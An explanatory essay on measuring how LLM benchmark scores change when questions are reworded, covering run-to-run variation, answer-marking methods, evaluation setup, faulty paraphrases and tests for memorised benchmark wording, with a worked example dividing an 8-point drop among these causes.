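The number of repeated runs of one wording has to match the number of wordings being compared. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a certain question correctly, whatever the wording. Two runs will include both a right and a wrong answer 9.5% of the time, while six runs will do so 26.5% of the time. A tester who compared six wordings with only two runs of one wording would mistakenly attribute the extra 17 percentage points to wording.

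This control is necessary even with random sampling turned off. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) removed random sampling and fixed the random seed, but accuracy still varied over 20 identical runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites evidence that accuracy can vary by a few points in this way, especially for reasoning models, because a small early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

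Repeated runs can also show that the wording does matter. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. When the researchers sent each of 300 requests ten times without changing it, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09. Across paraphrases of the instruction, it was 0.52, far more than chance variation could explain.

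For a net drop, the tester needs to know how far apart two single runs can be by chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of σ between identical runs, the smallest gap that stands out is about

1.96 × σ × √2

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, measured σ before making any comparisons. Three repeats of each combination of model and condition gave a σ of 0.70 points, so *DecoyCount* treats gaps under 1.93 points as no difference. GPT-6 Astra varied least and Kimi K3 most, so a threshold measured on one model may not suit another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points when researchers repeated the same experiment.

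It is better still to repeat the perturbed wording too. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly in the original wording, and q its chance in the new one. If the runs are independent, two runs of the original flip with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the rewording with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

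extra flips due to wording = (p − q)²

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.6 in the original wording and q = 0.9 in the new wording. The result will flip between right and wrong 42% of the time across one run of each wording, but 48% of the time across two runs of the original. A tester who repeated only the original might therefore conclude that wording had no effect. Repeating both wordings gives an average flip rate of 33%, and the remaining 9 points of the 42% are due to the wording.

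If a tester runs each prompt only once, they can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs, so they can give only an upper bound on the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* divides the variation in a model's results into parts due to the item, the wording and the run. It ran each prompt once, so it describes its figure for wording as an upper bound.

To find out whether one particular change matters, such as swapping a patient's gender, the tester should compare it with neutral paraphrases and not only with repeats, because any rewording may change some answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) made both comparisons for such changes. Of 14 effects that were significant against repeated answers, 12 were not significant against paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the difference this explains.

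### Marking the answers again

A marking program that accepts only "Santiago" will reject "The capital is Santiago", so a harmless change of phrasing can look like an error. Many multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring instead of reading the model's text. The program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. That probability depends on the option's wording as well as its meaning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose the correct option "charge of -3" only after the researchers added the phrasing "negative three charge".

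Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known figure for sensitivity to prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the questions the same and changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and estimated the accuracy gap between the best and the worst. The largest gap was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5.

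Even 7.5 points isn't comparable with a drop from the original wording, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across formats, and trying more formats can only increase it. It is more troubling that changing the format can reverse the ranking of two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had about a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different format.

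Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They first scored the results with the usual methods (log-likelihood for multiple choice, answer matching for most free-text tasks). They then scored them with an LLM judge, a language model that compares each written answer with the correct one.

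On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between their rankings under different templates. The last column comes from human markers, who checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

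| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The results for ARC-Challenge support Hua and colleagues' conclusion well, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings varied considerably with the judge. The human markers also found that whether Gemma 2 was right depended on the template for almost half of the questions. Over all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions got mixed marks, although Hua and colleagues present their human check as evidence that templates hardly matter. Their main measure, the standard deviation of accuracy, can't detect this instability if losses and gains cancel.

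Their comparison also changed both the marking and how the model answered. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities for the options, while the judge reads an answer the model has written. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write. The MATH benchmark is a cleaner case because a program extracted the written answers and recognised equivalent expressions. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the judge, so a marking program can work well if it accepts equivalent answers.

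The two studies are compatible. Sclar and colleagues mostly used log-likelihood-style ranking, and found even larger gaps when a program required the output to begin with the exact answer, as expected if Hua and colleagues' explanation is right. But nobody re-marked the 2023 outputs with a judge, so we don't know how many of the 76 points came from marking. The models were also older, and most had no training in following instructions. The figure shows how badly a 2023 model could do on one task, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models.

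An LLM judge needs its own control. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that judges disagree with themselves even on identical prompts, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes verdicts that depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge rated answer relevance twice on identical retrieved material and gave averages of 0.49 and 0.41. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies from two different judges on ARC-Challenge.

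To apply this control, a tester saves the full outputs and marks both the original and perturbed answers again with the same method and instructions. Re-marking only the perturbed answers with a more lenient method would make the drop look too small, because that method would usually raise the original score too. Marking some answers twice shows how much the judge varies, and people can check the answers whose marks changed.

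### Keeping the setup the same

Testers sometimes compare their own score on reworded questions with a published score on the originals. This is risky because the two tests may also have used different prompts or settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond use four different prompts, and that their default temperatures, which control how random the answers are, range from 0 to 1.

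Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeated runs in a single configuration varied by a similar amount. This is a reason to distrust a 6-point gap on GPQA Diamond, whatever change is thought to have caused it.

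Other differences in setup can matter more. The reported score on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 was 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, though it couldn't tell which ones. The company that hosts an open model can matter even more. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers or set lower length limits than they advertised, and one ignored the requested level of reasoning.

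Errors from the service hosting the model can affect one wording more than another. If the paraphrases lead a model to write longer answers, a length limit will cut off more of them, and the scoring program will mark those as wrong. The tester should count failed and incomplete responses separately for each wording.

The control is to run both wordings through the same host with the same settings, mixing original and perturbed items so that a temporary problem with the host affects both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what has to stay constant when only the prompt's wording should vary: the task, the benchmark content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. When the questions themselves are reworded, the instructions also have to stay constant.

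### From a drop to a claim of overfitting

If a drop survives these controls, one possible cause is that the model has learned the benchmark's own wording. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, treat a drop as a sign of this. Their method, C-BOD, has a language model rephrase every question, leaves the answer options unchanged, and applies McNemar's test to the pairs. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

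χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the p-value is below 0.05 and b is greater than c, C-BOD labels the model as overfitted. For the 100 pairs with 9 losses and 3 gains, χ² is 3 and p is 0.08, so the model would escape the label. (The exact test gave 0.15. The formula is an approximation that works well only with many more flips.)

Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 32 models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku rephrased the questions, 22 of the 27 open models and all five GPT models had significant drops in accuracy, or 84% of the total. The paper's headline average drop of 2.75% is a percentage of each model's original score, so a model that scored 60% would lose less than 2 points. That average covers only the open models with significant drops. The average for all 27 open models was 2.15%. GPT-4o went from 83.9% to 81.5%.

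With so many questions, the test can detect very small effects. Llama 8B was labelled as overfitting after its accuracy fell from 45.9% to 45.2%. McNemar's test gives good evidence that such a drop isn't due to chance in the choice of questions, but it can't distinguish between a model that memorised the original wording and paraphrases that are harder or less clear.

Some of the paper's own examples change the meaning of the question. "Which of the following is NOT a characteristic of bacteria?" became a question about which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". The new version is clumsier, and not every characteristic is a defining trait. In a mathematics example, the original divides 7 by the reciprocal of a number, while the rephrased version divides 7 by the number itself. These are different equations, and as printed neither has a solution that fits the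 rest of the question. Cohen-Inger and colleagues used several checks, including a manual review of about 20% of the MMLU questions, but faulty items evidently remained.

They also argue that larger and more accurate open models lost more because they depend more on the benchmark's phrasing. Poor paraphrases would produce the same pattern. Suppose 3% of the paraphrased questions are unanswerable, and every model guesses among four options on those questions. A model with 88% accuracy would lose about 1.9 points, while one with 28% accuracy would lose about 0.1, because its accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the five GPT models, however, the most accurate lost the least.

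Results on a second benchmark, GPQA, count against overfitting as the main cause. Cohen-Inger and colleagues chose GPQA partly because it is newer, and they suggest that models have not yet overfitted to it. But Gemma 2B lost 14.9% of its original score on GPQA, compared with 1.9% on MMLU, and Gemma 7B lost 10.6%, compared with 1.6%. Different models rephrased the two benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. Marking errors may also have affected the GPQA results, since one reasoning model scored 16.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

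Navarro Carranza (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from a much smaller study. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised questions or may rely on surface patterns. He acknowledges that some paraphrases added or left out information, that strict answer formats caused some errors, and that he didn't check whether the questions were in the training data.

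### Testing for memorised wording

A better test applies the same kind of paraphrasing to questions the model has probably seen and to others it can't have seen. Memorisation can explain a drop only on the first set, whereas harder wording should lower accuracy on both.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with puzzles in which a model must decide which of two things a sentence refers to. It takes 100 puzzles from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) and 100 from the WinoGrande test set, and rewords them so that the missing word comes last. Much of the WSC has appeared on the web, but the WinoGrande test labels are private, so models are unlikely to have learned those answers.

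| Model | WSC, original | WSC, reworded | WinoGrande test, original | WinoGrande test, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 88% | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 58% | 73% | 64% |
| OPT 66B | 82% | 58% | 71% | 52% |
| Average of ten models | 82% | 58% | 68% | 59% |

All ten models lost more accuracy on the WSC puzzles than on the other set, an average of about 24 points compared with 9. If rewording made both sets harder by the same amount, memorisation could explain about 15 points of the WSC drop.

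That estimate depends on the two sets being similar in other ways. The WSC originals were easier for the models, so accuracy could fall further on them, and many scores on the reworded versions were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Moving the missing word also changed the scoring, from comparing the probabilities of the text after the missing word to comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers.

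Gevers and colleagues also saw a drop without verbatim memorisation. They searched the Pythia models' training data and found none of the puzzles in WinoGrande's validation set, yet Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 63% to 52% when they reworded that set.

Questions written after a model's training data was collected are the safest choice for the unseen set. They should match the old ones in subject, format and accuracy before rewording, and the same person or program should reword both sets. The tester should also check that the new questions aren't close copies of old ones.

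A tester can also ask someone who hasn't seen the originals to paraphrase the perturbed items in plain language. The result will usually be as clear as the original but worded differently. If accuracy recovers, the first paraphrase was probably unclear, because the model can succeed without the original wording. If it doesn't, either the model depends on the original wording or the first paraphrase lost some of the meaning. Comparing the new version with the original will usually show which.

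Other researchers look for a pattern in the drops. *SPENCE* (2026) ranked paraphrases of database questions by how much their grammar differed from the original, and found that accuracy fell as the difference grew. Memorisation could explain this, but heavily rearranged sentences may also be harder to follow. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared drops in six MMLU subjects with how often their questions appeared online. Law and ethics had the largest drops, and their questions were among those that appeared online most often. Six subjects are too few to establish a link, and in law a small change of wording can easily change the right answer.

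The absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased test questions in the training data also inflate scores, and that a search for matching text won't find them. A model trained on several versions of a question may do well on another version without being able to answer new questions of the same kind.

### An 8-point drop divided among its causes

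A hypothetical example shows how the controls work together. A developer reports 88% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and a tester gets 80% on paraphrased versions. The tester then applies the controls one after another.

| Step | Original | Perturbed | Drop | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the published score with one run on the paraphrases | 88.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 | |
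| Run the originals in the tester's own setup | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 | Setup: 1.5 |
| Average six runs of each wording | 86.0% | 80.5% | 5.5 | Run-to-run variation: 1.0 |
| Accept equivalent answers | 87.0% | 83.5% | 3.5 | Marking: 2.0 |
| Remove 40 pairs with faulty paraphrases | 87.0% | 84.5% | 2.5 | Faulty items: 1.0 |

The repeated runs also show how many flips the wording causes. Suppose two runs of the original differ in correctness on 5% of questions, two runs of the paraphrase differ on 7%, and a run of the original differs from a run of the paraphrase on 12%. Runs with the same wording differ on an average of 6% of questions, so half of the flips would have happened without any rewording.

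To explain the remaining 2.5 points, the tester collects 1,000 questions written after the model's training, paraphrases them in the same way and applies the same controls. Accuracy is 1.5 points lower on the paraphrases than on the new questions, which can't be due to memorised wording. This drop is due to harder questions if people also find the paraphrases harder; otherwise, the model has trouble with wording that people can handle. The other 1.0 point of the original 2.5 is the estimated effect of memorisation.

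The share of the drop attributed to each cause depends on the order of the steps. An answer may be both badly marked and a reply to a faulty question, in which case its effect is attributed to whichever problem is controlled for first. The last figure is also very uncertain because it is the difference between two small drops. If 8% of the pairs in each set still flip, its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points. To detect a true 1-point effect reliably, the tester would need about 12,600 pairs in each set.
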